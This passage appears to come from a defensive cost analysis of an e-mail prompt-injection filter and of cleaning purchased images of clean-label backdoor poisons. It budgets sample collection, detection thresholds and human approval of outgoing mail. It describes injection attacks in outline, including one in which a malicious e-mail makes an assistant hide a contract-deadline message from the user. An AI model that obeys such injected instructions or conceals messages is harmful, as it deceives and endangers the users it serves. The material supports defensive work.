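Dziemian and colleagues planned quarterly competitions because fixed collections of attacks go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the Arena between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026. If each round had a prize pool of $40,000, the prizes alone would total $240,000. Few companies would pay that for one filter, but the Arena's sponsors, which include several large developers, can share the cost.

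A company could renew its samples when its traffic changes instead of at fixed intervals. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors the activations produced by incoming attacks and signals when they have changed enough to justify adding a new source or recalibrating. This could avoid needless renewals, though someone must still collect and label new samples after each signal.

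### How many verified samples defences assume

For cleaning training data, the published methods need very different numbers of verified samples.

| Method | Verified samples |
|---|---|
| SAGE | 20 clean images and 2 confirmed poisons |
| Frequency detector, MW-Net | 100 clean images |
| Confusion training | 250 to 2,000 clean images in its tests |
| MNTD, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | 1,000 clean images |
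| De-Pois | 10,000 clean images |

De-Pois compares untrusted data with a trusted reference set, which by default is a fifth of the training set. Han and colleagues report that its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the reference set shrinks to 0.5% of the training set, which would be 250 images in CIFAR-10.

If each check costs $10, verifying 10,000 images costs $100,000 and verifying 22 costs $220. But $220 understates the cost, because someone must first find the two confirmed poisons that SAGE needs.

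### The cost of finding two poisons

Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen image is a poison and that the inspector recognises it. After $n$ inspections, the chance of having found fewer than two poisons is

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

Setting this to 5% gives $n\approx 4.74/p$ when $p$ is small. The table shows roughly how many inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least two poisons. The miss rates come from Zeng and colleagues, who measured 8.3% for changed labels and 86% for changed images with correct labels.

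| Share of the data poisoned | Inspector misses none | Inspector misses 8.3% | Inspector misses 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 50 | 340 |
| 1% | 475 | 515 | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 4,740 | 5,170 | 33,900 |

These figures assume that each miss happens by chance. If inspectors can't see a particular kind of alteration at all, more inspections won't help.

Using ordinary annotators to narrow the search helps very little with clean-label poisons. Suppose they look at 3,400 images, 34 of them poisoned. At the error rates in Zeng and colleagues' study, they would flag about 5 of the poisons and 307 clean images. A specialist would then have to check 312 images to confirm those 5. Without the annotators, the specialist would have to check 475 randomly chosen images to find as many. The annotators' 3,400 checks would therefore save 163 specialist checks, which saves money only if a specialist's check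 costs more than about 21 times as much as an annotator's.

A screen that raised the share of poisoned images among those inspected from 1% to 10% would save much more, because a reliable inspector would need 46 checks instead of 475.

### A budget for the e-mail filter

Suppose general staff cost $30 an hour and security specialists $90. Checking an e-mail and removing personal details takes two minutes and costs $1. A specialist needs ten minutes to write an attack for training, which costs $15. An outside tester needs 20 minutes to write one for the test set, try it on the assistant and record the result, which costs $30.

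| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benign e-mails for training and for setting the threshold | 4,000 × $1 | $4,000 |
| Spot checks of public attacks | 200 × $1 | $200 |
| Attacks aimed at the company's own tools | 300 × $15 | $4,500 |
| Reading alarms in the benign test | 100 × $1 | $100 |
| Attacks for the test set | 200 × $30 | $6,000 |
| Renewals during the year | 4 × $2,750 | $11,000 |
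| Total for the first year | | $25,800 |

For the benign test, the company runs the filter on 6,000 fresh e-mails, and the budget allows for 100 alarms. At each renewal, the company pays for 500 benign e-mails, 50 training attacks and 50 test attacks. With 50 test attacks, it can measure a 90% detection rate only to within about 8 percentage points, so it would notice a large fall in detection but could easily miss a small one.

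The attacks that specialists and testers write account for $19,500, or about three-quarters of the total. If each attack took twice as long to write, the total would rise to $45,300. Relying on public attacks alone would save $4,500 at the start, but the main aim in LLMail-Inject was to make the assistant send an e-mail, so the filter would have no examples of attacks on the company's refund tool.

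The company would also save money by using public benign e-mails instead of its own. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds on artificial e-mails and an earlier test set, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%. On 1,000 real office e-mails from the Enron collection, the four detectors flagged between 0% and 5.7%. That is fairly close to the target, but the company would still need its own customers' e-mails to set the final threshold.

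### A budget for cleaning purchased images

Suppose the company buys 50,000 photographs to train its classifier of returned goods, and 1% of them are clean-label poisons. A specialist charges $10 to check a photograph against the photographer's original and never makes a mistake. The company plans to use SAGE.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search for two poisons | 475 × $10 | $4,750 |
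| Clean reference images | found during the search | $0 |
| Test with planted poisons | 16 hours × $90 | $1,440 |
| Search in one further delivery | 475 × $10 | $4,750 |
| Total | | $10,940 |

The search also yields about 470 verified clean images. Because there are only two classes, "damaged" and "intact", the company could use 20 images as references and the rest to measure how many clean images SAGE removes. The company needs to do a new search for the next delivery because it may contain a different attack.

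The total depends heavily on how common the poisons are. If their share were 0.1%, each search would take about 4,740 inspections and cost $47,400. The company doesn't know the share in advance, so it should set a spending limit before it starts searching.

Finding no poison in 475 inspections is not strong evidence that the data is safe. The company can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.6% of the photographs are poisoned, which could still mean some 300 photographs. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label backdoor that works with only 0.05% of the training data poisoned. Ruling out that share with the same confidence would take about 6,000 inspections and cost $60,000.

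The company would still have 475 verified clean images, more than enough for the methods that need 100. If it needed 1,000, it could take new photographs itself for $2,000, at $2 each, compared with $10,000 to verify 1,000 purchased images. But the new photographs would have to cover every kind of product in the purchased set, including those the company doesn't keep in its warehouse.

### What another use case can reuse

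If the company later builds an assistant that manages staff calendars, it can reuse the collection software, the labelling instructions and many of the attack techniques. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested how well attacks carry over by running their collected e-mails on GPT-4o. The original attacks succeeded 58% of the time against an e-mail assistant and 37% against a simple coding assistant. After a language model rewrote them for new goals, 28% succeeded in uploading a file and 45% in deleting a calendar entry. Old attacks are therefore a useful starting point, but the company has to test them again.

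| Part | For the calendar assistant |
|---|---|
| Collection software and labelling instructions | Reuse |
| Training attacks | Rewrite for the new tools, then test again |
| Benign samples and hard benign samples | Rebuild from the new assistant's traffic |
| Alarm threshold | Set again |
| Test set | Rebuild |
| Activation probe, if the underlying model changes | Retrain |

If rewriting an old attack costs $5 instead of $15, reuse cuts the first-year budget by only 19%, to $20,800. It saves $3,000 on the original training attacks and $2,000 on those in the renewals, but the company must still pay for new benign samples and new tests.

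More of the image-cleaning work can be reused, because SAGE's feature extractor doesn't need retraining for each photograph collection. Han and colleagues warn that it may work less well on medical images and that other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. The confirmed poisons can be reused only against similar attacks.

### Limits on actions and provenance checks

The company could spend some of this money on restricting what the assistant may do, for example by requiring a person to approve every e-mail it sends to a new address. Building this might take a specialist 40 hours, or $3,600. If staff approve 200 messages a day at five seconds each, their time would add about $2,100 over 250 working days. The total of $5,700 is less than a quarter of the filter's budget. The rule also needs no samples of attacks, so it doesn't go out of date when attackers change their wording.

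Such a rule would have stopped the attacks in LLMail-Inject, which all tried to send a message to an outside address, if the person approving the message noticed the address. But it would not stop every harmful action. In one scenario from the Arena, a malicious e-mail tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant sends nothing, so there is nothing to approve, and the user has no reason to suspect a message is missing. The company should therefore first limit actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as refunds and outgoing messages, and then judge whether the remaining harm justifies a filter.

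For purchased data, the company can check provenance, meaning where each file came from and who has handled it. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a very large image dataset by buying expired web domains to which the dataset linked. In a set of 50,000 photographs, 0.01% is five files, which random inspection would probably miss. If the compiler of such a dataset publishes a digital fingerprint of every file, a buyer's computer can check for later replacements in minutes, but it can't detect poison that was already in a file when the compiler recorded its fingerprint. To check for that, the company needs the photographers' originals or a vendor who can show who took and edited each picture. A specialist's 20-hour audit of the vendor's records costs $1,800, compared with $4,750 for one search of 475 images. A dishonest vendor could forge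 the records, so the company should still compare some of the photographs with originals obtained directly from the photographers.
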